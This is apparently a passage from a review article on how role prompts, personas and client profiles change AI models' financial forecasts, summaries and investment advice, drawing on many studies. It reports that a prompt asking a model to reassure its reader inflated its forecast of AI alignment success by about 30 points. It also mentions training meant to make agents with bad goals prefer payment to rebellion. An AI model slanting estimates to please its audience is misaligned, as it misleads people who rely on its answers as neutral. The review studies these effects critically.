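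After the filter had removed descriptions with a slant, the more than two thousand that remained brought no measurable gain in accuracy over prompts without them, and the forecasts were almost identical. For inflation in the current year, the standard deviation across the personas was 0.03 percentage points in the median round, compared with 0.16 among the human forecasters. In at least half of the rounds, the middle half of the personas all gave the same figure. The shared data and the request for one decimal place probably contributed to this agreement.

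A small trial with GPT-4o in April 2025 added a goal instead of removing one. The experimenter asked the model for the probability that researchers would solve AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, before 2040. Each prompt named either a researcher or a policy-maker as the reader, and half of the prompts also said that the model was trying to reassure that person. Changing the reader hardly affected the forecast, but the request to reassure raised it by about 30 percentage points for both readers.

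The trial used a single question, with only eight answers per version, and it changed the audience rather than the adviser. But the difference is large, and it came from a few words that don't mention AI. A bank that tells its chatbot to keep customers calm may get more optimistic forecasts as well as a gentler tone.

The same pattern appears when prompts assign legal roles with explicit goals. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two models summarise 200 judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The prosecutor prompt included the duty under Swiss law to consider evidence on both sides. The defence lawyer prompt included instructions to give arguments that support the client and reply to likely counterarguments.

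In a preliminary test with OpenAI's o1, another model compared each summary with a neutral one from a law blog and rated its bias from 0 to 10, mainly by what it left out. Summaries written in the role of a judge averaged 6.5. The prosecutor's summaries scored only 0.15 points higher, although the title might suggest a partisan, and the prosecutor's prompt described a balanced duty. Summaries by the three advocates (for the defence, the plaintiff and the respondent) scored about 0.5 points higher than the judge's. Every role came with its own instructions, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the title. The differences between roles are also modest compared with the judge's average of 6.5.

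### Where the goal does not explain the result

The result for the long-only investor fits the hypothesis less well. This role had an explicit instruction to lean toward strengths, yet it moved the neutral score by only 0.06 with identical text, about a quarter as much as the short seller. Perhaps the baseline analyst already gives the good news full weight, since the company's managers wrote much of the filing. An instruction to look for good news would then add little.

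With separate searches, the credit analyst role raised the neutral score in eleven of the twelve models, even though it required them to consider debt and the chance of credit trouble. This is probably because the role changed the question. Large companies usually repay their debts, so a report that looks mediocre to a shareholder can look reassuring to a lender.

The risk manager role also had opposite effects in different models. With separate searches, it lowered the neutral score in ten models but raised it in the two smallest Gemma models, by 0.11 and 0.18, although Asaad and colleagues write that the effect had the same direction in all twelve. The goal in a prompt therefore isn't enough to predict even whether the prompt will raise or lower the score in an untested model.

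A role title can also affect a model's output without pointing it in an obvious direction. *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?* (Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray, 2025) had a small model, Mistral 7B, reply to 15,206 posts about individual shares on the Reddit forum wallstreetbets. The same model then estimated, from each post and its reply, the probability that the share would rise. When the model was given no role, its replies raised this estimate by 3 percentage points compared with the post alone, while the real replies from forum members lowered it by 23 points. The AI replies were more bullish than the human ones even when the original post was bearish.

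Adding the sentence "You are a professional investor" reduced the gap between AI and human replies by about 14%. This reduction of 3 to 4 points was slightly more than the AI replies had added to the estimate without that sentence. In the professional role, the replies barely changed the estimate set by the post, and most of the remaining gap came from the forum members' pessimism. The word "professional" may imply caution, in which case the title also implies a goal. The result comes from a model released in 2023, so it is weak evidence about current chatbots.

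Another older study, *The Role of Roles* (Guler, Cahalane and colleagues, 2025), compared human roles with AI roles using 880 responses collected from OpenAI's models in October and November 2023. In one task, the model rated how likely an email was to be a phishing attempt, a message that tries to trick people into revealing information. Its ratings averaged 7.9 out of 10 in the role of a student and 8.8 in the role of a language model trained to detect phishing, and they varied much less in the AI role.

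This comparison changes the model's goal as well as its title, because a phishing detector is supposed to be suspicious. The emails also came from an earlier phishing experiment, so a model that suspected every message would have done best.

Their software launch test is more informative. The model had to decide whether to release a product with known defects, and the prompt said either "You work for eComSoft" or that the model was an AI system the company used for decision support. Neither version favours or opposes the launch. The scenario also asked the model to take the perspective of a shareholder or a user the defects might harm. Changing this perspective moved the launch rating by about 2.1 points on a seven-point scale in the human role and 0.9 points in the AI role. The role thus changed how strongly the model reacted to the assigned perspective. Comparing only the average recommendation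 in each role could miss this effect.

### Giving the model a real adviser's background

Financial advisers differ in more than their job titles, and their own investments may influence what they recommend. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, surveyed 190 advisers at private banks in Western Europe. Each adviser read descriptions of ten fictional clients and chose a portfolio for each, from 1 (least risky) to 7 (most risky). GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash-Lite then advised the same clients under two prompts. One gave the model a human adviser's age, sex, family, education, experience and personal portfolio, with an instruction to ignore any bias from this background. The other described the model only as a professional financial adviser.

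| Adviser | Mean portfolio, with background | Mean portfolio, without background |
|---|---|---|
| Human advisers | 3.68 | – |
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 3.50 |
| Gemini 2 Flash-Lite | 3.02 | 2.53 |

The background made GPT-4o more cautious and Gemini less cautious. Under the paper's assumptions, one step on the scale changes the expected return by about one percentage point a year, so these shifts of 0.5 to 0.7 steps are large enough to matter over a working life. But a higher expected return is not better for every client, and neither the human average nor the model's can be treated as the correct answer.

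Only Gemini's recommendations followed the individual adviser's taste for risk, as measured from the adviser's own holdings. When this measure rose by one standard deviation, the odds that Gemini recommended the riskiest portfolio rose 5.6-fold, compared with about 1.5-fold for the human advisers themselves. Such portfolios are rarely chosen, so a large change in the odds can still mean a small change in probability. GPT-4o showed no such link, even though the adviser's background had shifted its average recommendation.

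The comparison shows that the background still influenced Gemini's advice when the prompt told the model to ignore it. The background contained no goal for the client, but a portfolio full of shares implies an attitude to risk, and Gemini seems to have applied that attitude to the client's money. Baeckström and Matkovskyy also conclude that removing the background makes the link between holdings and advice disappear, but this was inevitable because a model can't follow holdings that are not in its prompt.

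Goals explain the largest role effects better than titles do, but they do not explain all of them. The main weakness of the evidence is that strong goals usually came with explicit instructions. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give the model the title "short seller" with the baseline analyst's instructions, and the title "financial analyst" with the short seller's instructions.

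### Whether a short seller should read differently

A defender of role prompts could reply that a short seller is supposed to read a filing differently. Companies present themselves favorably, and a reader who looks for hidden liabilities may notice what others miss. Cho and colleagues likewise describe selective interpretation as a professional norm for advocates. Asaad and colleagues accept that a short seller and a long-only investor can draw different conclusions from the same filing without either getting a fact wrong.

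One of their results supports this reply. In DeepSeek V3.1, the risk manager's neutral scores were more strongly associated with a share's volatility over the following month than those of any other role. Yet they were the worst guide to the following year's returns, since the companies with the highest scores did slightly worse than those with the lowest. The scores may therefore still help identify risk, which is a risk manager's job, even though they are poor for choosing shares.

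The reply justifies a different recommendation, but not a change in the score that the model was asked to keep neutral. A defence lawyer can argue for a client in court and still tell the client privately how a judge is likely to rule. Similarly, the models could have put the short seller's view in the personalised score and left the neutral score alone. But their task was harder than the lawyer's, because one part of the prompt asked for neutrality while another told them to distrust management. The spillover may partly reflect how they resolved that conflict.

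In court, a judge hears lawyers for both sides, but a saver who consults one chatbot may hear only one side. If she asks for a short seller's view, she knows to expect criticism and can ask for the opposite case. If a company has put the role in the system prompt, she usually can't see it and may mistake a selective reading of the facts for a neutral summary.

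## Telling the model to be an investor

In other experiments, the model fills in a questionnaire, gambles or picks investments as if it were a person with certain traits. Unlike a neutral score, these answers are supposed to change with the persona.

Playing an investor also differs from advising one. Suppose a 30-year-old keeps her whole pension in cash because she once lost money on a single share. A model that plays her well should choose cash, because it only has to reproduce her mistakes and how much risk she is willing to take. An adviser should also ask how much risk she is able to take, and explain that a broad fund is safer than a single share.

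### Filling in a broker's questionnaire

Brokers often use a short questionnaire to measure a new client's risk tolerance. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, gave the US broker Charles Schwab's questionnaire to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Two questions measure the investment horizon, meaning how long the money will stay invested and how quickly the client will then spend it. Five more produce a risk score from the client's knowledge, willingness to take risks, past investments, reaction to losses and preferred mix of risk and return.

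Each model completed the questionnaire 100 times per prompt, in a new conversation each time. The default prompt began "Suppose you are an individual investor", so the default profile is the model's idea of a typical investor rather than its behaviour without a persona. Other prompts replaced this sentence with, for example, "Suppose you are a risk-averse individual." The table gives the average risk score, followed by the average horizon score. Higher scores mean more risk and a longer horizon.

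| Stated attitude | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 24.7 / 16.9 | 20.0 / 18.0 | 19.7 / 17.7 |
| Risk-averse | 11.4 / 12.3 | 9.7 / 18.0 | 9.0 / 17.6 |
| Risk-neutral | 21.7 / 14.1 | 17.9 / 18.0 | 21.8 / 16.7 |
| Risk-seeking | 39.0 / 17.8 | 34.0 / 10.0 | 38.5 / 16.7 |

By default, Gemini and Llama scored as moderate investors and GPT as a moderately aggressive one. Gemini's answers stayed the same across the 100 runs, Llama's varied somewhat and GPT's varied most. When told to be a risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking investor, all three models followed the instruction, with risk scores of about 10 for risk-averse, about 20 for risk-neutral and 34 to 39 for risk-seeking. This was an easy test, though, because the prompt nearly gave the answer to one question, which was directly about willingness to take risks.

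The prompt didn't specify an investment horizon, and the models chose different ones. GPT gave the risk-seeking investor a longer horizon than the risk-averse one, Gemini gave a much shorter one, and Llama hardly changed it. Perhaps GPT treated the risk-seeker as a long-term stockholder and Gemini treated it as a speculator. An adviser who guessed the horizon could recommend quite different portfolios to the same client, depending on the guess.

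"Risk-neutral" also has two meanings. To an economist, a risk-neutral investor cares only about the expected return and accepts any risk that raises it. In the formula for the stock share, her risk aversion is zero and the share has no upper limit. The models instead gave her a score near their default, as though "neutral" meant "average". A developer who uses the word in its technical sense may get a much more cautious investor than intended.

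A low risk score doesn't always indicate a dislike of risk either. In all three models, a person with "no investing experience" scored lower (5 to 10) than a person described as risk-averse, partly because the questionnaire counts knowledge and past investments towards the risk score.

### Rich and poor gamblers

Unlike a questionnaire, a game records what the character actually does. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play a simulated slot machine as a rich, middle-income or poor person. Each session lasted up to 50 rounds, and in each round the model could bet or walk away. Each persona played 150 sessions, 50 on each of three machines with different odds.

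| Persona | Starting balance | Goal in the prompt | Mean rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." | 1.1 |
| Middle | $500 | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk." | 7.8 |
| Poor | $50 | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." | 37.4 |

Dubedy interprets the pattern through prospect theory, which holds that people avoid risk when they are ahead of some reference point and seek it when they are behind. But the rich persona was instructed to avoid risk and the poor one to take it, so these instructions alone could explain the pattern.

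Dubedy replies that the results go beyond the instructions, because the poor persona's prompt didn't tell it to label its strategy risk-seeking in about 85% of rounds or to play 34 times as long as the rich persona. That is true, but it only shows that the model worked out the details of a goal. The balance and the goal always changed together, so the results don't show that poverty caused the gambling.

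The questionnaire study suggests that the gamblers' stated goals, rather than their wealth, may explain the difference between them. It varied the investor's wealth without stating a goal, and the poorer investor was more cautious, with a risk score of 7 to 13 against 30 or 31 for the wealthier one. The studies used different models and tasks, so this comparison isn't conclusive. Swapping the rich and poor gamblers' goals would test the explanation directly.

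GPT-4.1's fairness ratings also differed little between the machines. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model rated a machine that paid out in 50% of rounds at 60 and one that paid out in 35% at 54, although the second loses the player an average of 30 cents per dollar bet. Because the persona hardly reacted to losing odds, it is a poor guide for anyone deciding when to stop.

### Fitting a utility function to the choices

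Scores and rounds played don't give a number for risk aversion that could go into a formula. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, estimated one from choices between pairs of gambles. They assumed that a model assigns each possible payoff x a utility u(x), and that an option is worth its average utility, weighted by the probabilities. The chance of choosing the riskier option is then

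P(risky) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [U(risky) − U(safe)]))

where U is the average utility and β measures how closely choices follow the difference. At β = 0 the choice is a coin flip, and a large β makes it nearly certain.

Suppose u(x) is the logarithm of x, which describes a moderately risk-averse person, and the choice is between $145 for certain and an even chance of $100 or $200. The gamble pays $150 on average, but its average utility is 4.952, which is lower than the 4.977 for the certain $145. With β = 40, the model would take the gamble 27% of the time. Fitting reverses this calculation to find the utility function and the β that make the observed choices most probable.

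Wang and colleagues tried many types of function and tested the best one on held-out choices. It predicted 94% of the choices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 83% of those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only 60% for a small DeepSeek reasoning model, where guessing would give about 50%. A risk-aversion figure for that last model would mean very little, however precise it looked. Even a good fit may apply only to the task used to estimate it, as Buchanan and Foster say of their own estimates from portfolio choices.

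The same study, which compared prompting with training, found that changing a prompt's tone from cautious to aggressive raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on a 13-item questionnaire from about 16 to 45. The instruction-trained Llama model's score rose from 15 to 42, but the score of the base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions, rose only from 21 to 31. Following a stated attitude therefore seems to depend partly on a general ability to follow instructions.

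Setting an exact degree of risk aversion was harder. The researchers chose a target utility function, generated the choices it implies, and put up to 40 of them in the prompt as examples. More examples did not bring the model closer to the target. They then trained the models on such choices, either to reproduce the right answer or, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), to favour it over the wrong one. With DPO, the models matched the target in 85% to 98% of new choices. The training had less effect outside finance, for example on health or social risks.

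Prompts may still be able to set a precise attitude, because the models in this test were small and had to infer the function from examples. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) instead put the function itself in the prompt, along with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". The character it describes should value an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38. All four of the paper's models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, followed this prompt readily.

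Dhoot and colleagues want AI agents with bad goals to prefer a modest payment to a risky rebellion, so they also tried to make the character permanent through training. In the original test format, this worked well in two Gemma models and much less well in two Qwen models. But the larger Gemma model became too cautious on every gamble where the character should be nearly indifferent.

### Telling a different preference from a mistake

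If a character acts against its description, the model may not have adopted the preference, or it may have adopted it and then chosen badly. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these causes. Their subject was social dilemmas rather than investing. Three models, each with about 30 billion parameters, played games about public goods, collective risks and shared resources, under 24 profiles that differed in what the character valued. The value of an outcome was

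U = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × payoff gap + e × environmental outcome

Here m, q and e are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and a is altruism. In the last round, leaving aside any habit of repeating the previous move, the probability of choosing action x from the 11 available is

P(x) = (1 − ε) × exp(β × U(x)) / Σ_y exp(β × U(y)) + ε / 11

The lapse rate ε is the share of moves made without regard to the outcomes. The full model also allows for short-sighted planning in earlier rounds.

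If a character who should care only about the partner contributes nothing to the public good, that single move could reflect either an error or selfishness. Over many games, errors are spread across all 11 actions regardless of the payoffs, while a selfish character keeps choosing the action that gives it the highest payoff. Abels and colleagues therefore used 500 scenarios per game, ran 100 of them ten times each, and estimated the preferences and the errors together.

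The models clearly distinguished extreme profiles. Characters with an intended altruism of 0 and 1 behaved as if it were 0.05 and 0.93, respectively. Finer differences largely disappeared. Characters with intended weights on money of one third and one half behaved as if the weights were 0.47 and 0.48. These averages cover profiles that also differed in other ways, but they suggest that a model may not distinguish "somewhat cautious" from "fairly cautious" when acting on the description.

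Some of the gap between instruction and behaviour came from preferences that differed from the instructions, rather than from error. Allowing for these differences improved predictions of new choices, even after the researchers had re-estimated the errors. The character told to care only about the environment also gave it a weight of 0.99 in one game but 0.42 in another. However, the split between preference and error depends on the assumed formulas, and the researchers tested only one wording of each profile.

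In the same study, models without a persona valued the partner's payoff about as much as their own in standard one-off choice tasks, but gave it almost no weight in the games. Questionnaires made up of such tasks may therefore not predict how models act in games.

### Trained and prompted personality

Training can also give a model a personality without mentioning risk. *More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to train four small models towards "Thinking" (logic and consistency) or "Feeling" (empathy and personal values), two poles of the Myers-Briggs personality test. It also tested the original models with a short prompt for each personality. The table shows how often each version chose the gamble with the more variable payoff.

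| Model | Unchanged | Thinking prompt | Feeling prompt | Thinking training | Feeling training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 23% | 23% | 51% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 30% | 42% | 47% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71% | 73% | 75% | 68% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 43% | 38% | 76% | 75% |

Liu and colleagues then gave the trained models the opposite prompt. The effect of training kept its direction in 73.9% of comparisons across all tasks, and they conclude that trained tendencies persist. On these risk choices, however, the effect reversed in five of eight comparisons. The Feeling-trained Llama 3.2 3B fell from 70% to 24%, below the unchanged model's 54%.

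In every model, the two opposite prompts moved the choices in the same direction. In Llama 3.2 3B, both cut the rate of riskier choices to 23%. Much of the effect may therefore come from adding any such instruction, including the demand in both prompts to follow the output format exactly, and little from the personality it names. This weakens the case that prompts control risk-taking better than training does. Someone who tested only the Thinking prompt could have concluded that logical characters avoid risk.

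### Why one questionnaire score is weak evidence

Cho, Bae and Kim kept the order and wording of the questions fixed across repeats, so Gemini's steady score shows only that its answers to an identical test varied little, not that it has a stable character. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) varied both order and wording in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. In their test, PERSIST, they gave 25 open models two standard personality questionnaires in 250 orders and with 100 rewordings of each question, all at temperature zero.

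Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, the answers to a single question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Larger models' answers varied less overall, but for the four largest, rewording added to the variation that reordering caused. Asking models to reason first usually made their answers vary more. Compared with the plain assistant's answers, answers varied less when models answered as a Buddhist monk and more when they answered as a character with schizophrenia.

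A trait score averages several questions, so it can be steadier than each answer. With nine questions and independent errors of 0.3 each, the average would have an error of only 0.1. But the errors may not be independent, because one change of order affects the whole questionnaire. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. Self-descriptions can't support such a broad claim, and newer models do better on at least one task.

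*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing. The researchers changed the order, layout and answer format, reworded the question in 37 ways and added irrelevant details in 31 other versions. The choices of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed. For Claude Opus 5, the sure amount it treated as equal to the gamble shifted by about 1.5 tokens when the options appeared together instead of separately.

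Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the steady models calculate the expected payoff, which is the same however the question is worded. This may also explain why reasoning did not help in PERSIST, where there was nothing to calculate. A model that answers consistently across wordings can still become more cautious as the stakes rise. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the expected payoff to avoid the risk. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure rose from 10% to 24%. A questionnaire about small sums could therefore give the wrong idea of how a model would handle someone's life savings.

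### From playing an investor to advising one

Some models choose differently for themselves and for a person. Mikaelson and colleagues repeated the token gamble and asked each model to decide either for itself or for a human whose preferences it had to estimate. On their scale, a risk-neutral model values the gamble at about 9.5 tokens. Kimi K3 valued it at 9.6 for itself and 7.8 for a human, and Claude Opus 5 at 9.1 and 8.0. GPT-5.6 Sol valued it at 9.5 for both. Five of the nine models were more cautious for a human than for themselves, so a risk attitude measured when a model decides for itself may not hold when it decides for someone else. Similarly, Dhoot and colleagues found that trained caution carried over only weakly from decisions about the model's own money to decisions about a user's.

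Playing a type of investor is also easier than predicting a particular one. In *Do LLM Personas Dream of Bull Markets?* (Borman, Leontjeva and colleagues, 2024), personas with different personality profiles showed roughly the risk appetite that research on people would predict. But when the pilot study *Beyond Behavioral Accuracy* (2026) compared simulations with the records of individual investors, GPT-5.6 Sol was correct in 79.2% of cases about whether they traded, compared with 79.8% for a simple rule that assumes recent activity continues. It also predicted only 35% of the actual trades, and for one participant the simulated portfolio lost 8.4% while the real one gained 11.0%.

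So models can follow a stated attitude, at least an extreme one, which an adviser must be able to do to take a client's risk tolerance into account. Cho, Bae and Kim go further and argue that if persona prompts work, models will be able to give advice that matches an investor's preferences. Their experiment can't support this, because no model in it gave advice. A model could perfectly play the woman with her pension in cash and still recommend that she hold cash for the next 35 years, or recommend something else the next time she asked.

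## Changing what the model is told about the client

An adviser should recommend a smaller share of stocks to a cautious client than to a bold one. To see whether models do this, researchers keep the adviser's role fixed and change only the client's profile. How much the advice should change depends on how much the profile reveals about the client, and people's statements about their own risk tolerance are unreliable.

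### The same client, two years apart

In the US Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, people choose among four statements about investing, which range from being unwilling to take any financial risk to being willing to take substantial risks. Of the 3,712 households where the same person answered in both 2007 and 2009, 41% chose a different statement the second time, and 7.5% moved by at least two levels.

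Some of these people may really have changed their minds, since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews. But the average answer barely moved, and people also change their answers in calmer times. In the Basel–Berlin Risk Study, 171 people rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10 twice, six months apart, and 36% changed their rating by at least two points.

In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues measured how such changes affect a model's advice. They drew 800 households from the US survey and wrote two prompts for each. Both told the model it was acting as a financial adviser and gave the client's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets in 2007. One prompt included the client's 2007 answer to the risk question, and the other included the 2009 answer. Seven models then recommended what percentage of the financial assets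 to hold in stocks. The swing is the average absolute difference between the two recommendations. All figures in the table are percentage points.

| Model | Swing, all clients | Swing, answer changed | Same prompt twice | Change per answer level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 | 19.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 | 22.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 | 26.7 |
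| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 | 28.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 | 28.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 | 28.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 | 27.8 |

The swing is 24 to 35 points for clients whose answer changed and 10 to 16 points over all clients, most of whom gave the same answer twice. Variation between repeated runs is far smaller in every model, so nearly all of the swing comes from the client's answer. A client with $50,000 who ticked the neighbouring statement instead would typically move $10,000 to $14,000 into or out of stocks.

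Rewording the prompt made little difference to a model's swing. For the first 100 households, Bakshi and colleagues tried telling the model in the system prompt that it was a fiduciary, who must act in the client's best interest. They also tried having the client speak in the first person and asking the model for a split between stocks, bonds and cash. No change lowered a model's swing by more than 1.4 points or raised it by more than 2.5. The fiduciary instruction may still have changed the average recommendation.

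To see how recommendations changed across the whole scale, they also described 100 households from the 2022 survey eleven times each, once for each answer from 0 to 10. The recommended share of stocks rose by 5 to 8 percentage points for each point on the scale. At an answer of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to any of the 100 clients, whatever their age or wealth. Based on actual holdings in the survey, the same households would hold between 26% and 37% in stocks across the entire scale. But many people never adjust their portfolios, so their holdings are a poor standard for good advice.

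Younger clients receive the least stable advice. The swing averaged 20 points for clients under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people change their answers more often, and the models' advice shifts more with each change. For older clients, the models limit the share of stocks they recommend, however bold the answer. Poorer clients had larger swings too, but most of that gap disappeared once the researchers took age into account.

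### How much a new answer should count

A large swing doesn't by itself show that the models overreact. Bakshi and colleagues therefore estimated how far the advice should move if the models allowed for the unreliability of the answer. They used classical test theory, which treats an answer as a true attitude plus noise:

x = t + e

Here x is the stated answer, t is the attitude and e is the noise. The reliability of the answer is the share of its variance that comes from the attitude. If the attitude stays the same and the noise is unrelated across the two interviews, the two answers have only the attitude in common, so their correlation equals the reliability. In the US survey this correlation is 0.47.

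The adviser also knows the client's age, wealth and other facts, which predict 21% of the variance in the answers. Suppose we divide that variance into 100 parts. Attitude accounts for 47 and noise for 53. The facts predict 21 of the 47 parts that come from attitude and, by assumption, none of the noise. This leaves 79 parts that the facts do not predict, of which 26 are attitude and 53 are noise. When a client's answer differs from what the facts suggest, only 26/79 of the difference is likely to be real. In symbols, the weight on the answer is

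weight = (reliability − share predicted by facts) / (1 − share predicted by facts)
= (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

and the best estimate of the attitude is

estimate = prediction from facts + weight × (answer − prediction from facts)

If the statements are numbered from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk), a client who chooses level 3 when the facts suggest level 2 has an estimated attitude of 2.33. Changing the client's choice by one level changes the estimate by only a third of a level.

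To turn this estimate into a recommendation, the researchers needed to know how each model would advise a client whose attitude to risk it was sure of. They repeated the test on the first 200 households, adding a line that said answers to the risk question are very reliable, and fitted a straight-line rule to the advice. They then applied that rule to the discounted estimate to get the benchmark. The actual swings ranged from 2.4 times the benchmark for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 3.3 times for Mistral Large 4.

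Most of the size of these ratios comes from the survey. The ratio is roughly k / 0.33, where k is the model's normal response to the answer divided by its response when told that the answer is very reliable. A model that responds equally strongly in both cases has a k of 1 and a ratio of about 3, regardless of the size of its swing. The audit supplies the value of k, which was 0.96 to 1.00 for five models, 0.89 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.77 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Most of the models therefore respond about as strongly to an ordinary answer as to one described as very reliable.

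The swings count as excessive only under five assumptions:

- The answer is attitude plus noise, and the noise is unrelated to the attitude.
- The noise is also unrelated to the client's age, wealth and other facts.
- The advice changes in a straight line with the answer and the facts.
- The correlation between the two interviews measures the reliability of the answer.
- A model that is told the answer is very reliable responds to it without any discount.

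A straight line fits only approximately, since the recommendations start near zero and flatten out at the bold end of the longer scale. Treating the four statements as rough divisions of a continuous scale lowers the ratios to between 2.0 and 2.7. The last assumption would fail if a model already discounts the answer and ignores the added line, which would make the ratio too high, or if it takes the line as a request to give the answer more weight, which would make the ratio too low.

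The result depends most on reliability. The correlation of 0.47 understates reliability if some people really became bolder or more cautious between 2007 and 2009. It can also overstate reliability, because someone who misunderstands the question the same way twice gives consistent but wrong answers. The table shows how the result changes with the assumed reliability when the share predicted by the facts stays at 21%.

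| Assumed reliability | Weight on the answer | Actual swing divided by benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 (US survey, two years) | 0.33 | 2.4–3.3 |
| 0.57 (Basel–Berlin rating, six months) | 0.46 | 1.8–2.4 |
| 0.68 (average of stated risk measures in the same study) | 0.59 | 1.4–1.8 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.1–1.5 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 is statistically indistinguishable from the benchmark at a retest reliability of 0.80, but Bakshi and colleagues know of no single question with a reliability that high. The models therefore probably overreact to the answer, though "three times too much" is near the top of the plausible range.

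### Good personalisation or amplified noise

Stated risk tolerance dominates the advice in other tests too. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, had four GPT models divide money among 20 investment products for 1,000 invented clients. They then trained a simpler statistical model to predict each allocation from the client's profile and calculated how much each fact contributed to the prediction. For the allocation to stocks, risk tolerance carried 88% of the weight in GPT-4o and 54% to 69% in the three GPT-5.4 models. Their measure of concentration is

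concentration = Σ_j s_j²

where s_j is the share of the weight that fact j carries. It equals 1 when a single fact carries all of it. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for stocks, which is about 0.88², so the remaining 12% was spread thinly over many other facts.

Ross and Lo call this heuristic collapse and conclude that such advice only appears personal. They argue that the correct rule, whatever it is, should not depend almost entirely on one fact about the client. But the standard formula for the stock share depends on only one, the client's risk aversion, so by that formula a concentration of 1 would be ideal.

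The criticism is more convincing about a client's capacity to take risk, which the formula leaves out. Someone may be happy to gamble with money that she needs for rent next year. Suitability rules require an adviser to consider both willingness and capacity, and Ross and Lo found that the models concentrated on willingness. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, which gave leading models in 21 countries the same portfolio problem, also found that they did not account for the household's balance sheet even when the prompt stated it.

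The models did give some weight to client characteristics other than risk tolerance. In GPT-5.4, the client's liquid assets mattered more than risk tolerance for the allocation to cash, and having an education goal mattered most for tax-advantaged accounts. Making the models search the web did not reliably reduce the weight of risk tolerance in the stock allocation, which fell from 88% to 81% in GPT-4o but rose from 54% to 63% in GPT-5.4 Mini.

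Human advisers appear to react less. *From Humans to Algorithms* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2026), cited by Bakshi and colleagues, found that one model's advice responded about three times as strongly to declared risk tolerance as that of professional and lay human advisers. This could mean that the model overreacts or that people underreact. *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment without a language model, found that human advisers responded to clients broadly as portfolio theory suggests, but that their own characteristics and portfolios also influenced their recommendations. Other research has found that human advisers often give similar portfolios to quite different clients. For these reasons, human responses are useful for comparison, but models should not be expected to match them.

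Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) give a more favourable assessment in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*. They collected portfolios from 32 models for 64 investor profiles, which differed in risk preferences, home country, interest in sustainability, gender and investment experience. The models generally gave suitable advice that took important characteristics into account, and their portfolios would have performed about as well in the past as professionally managed ones. Larger models responded more to the client than smaller ones did, which the researchers considered a strength.

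Advice can change in the right direction when the client's details change and still be too cautious overall. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the models studied recommended more cautious portfolios than professional advisers did, with little reduction in long-term volatility. It estimates that this could cost investors up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested over 20 years.

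Fieberg and colleagues and Bakshi and colleagues can both be right, because they treat the client's answer differently. If the profile is fixed, "cautious" counts as a fact, and a model that reacts strongly to it looks well personalised. Two answers from the same person show that part of this reaction follows noise. Suppose the woman in the opening example gives an answer that implies a risk aversion of 3, and two years later gives one that implies 6, while her age and wealth suggest 4.5. Using the formula for the stock share, an adviser who takes each answer at face value recommends 51% in stocks and then 26%. If the adviser instead puts a weight of one third on the answer and two thirds on the estimate from her age and wealth, the risk aversion estimates become 4 and 5, and the recommendations 39% and 31%.

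If her risk aversion was 4.5 throughout, taking her answers at face value is as bad for her as a certain loss of $107 a year after the bold answer and $27 after the cautious one. Discounting the answers reduces these losses to about $7 and $4. But if the bold answer was accurate and her risk aversion is 3, discounting it costs her $40 a year, while following it costs nothing. If the assumptions hold, discounting does better on average but worse for clients whose answers are accurate. How much risk to take is also the client's decision, which is a reason to follow her answer regardless of the average result.

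### Three ways to steady the advice

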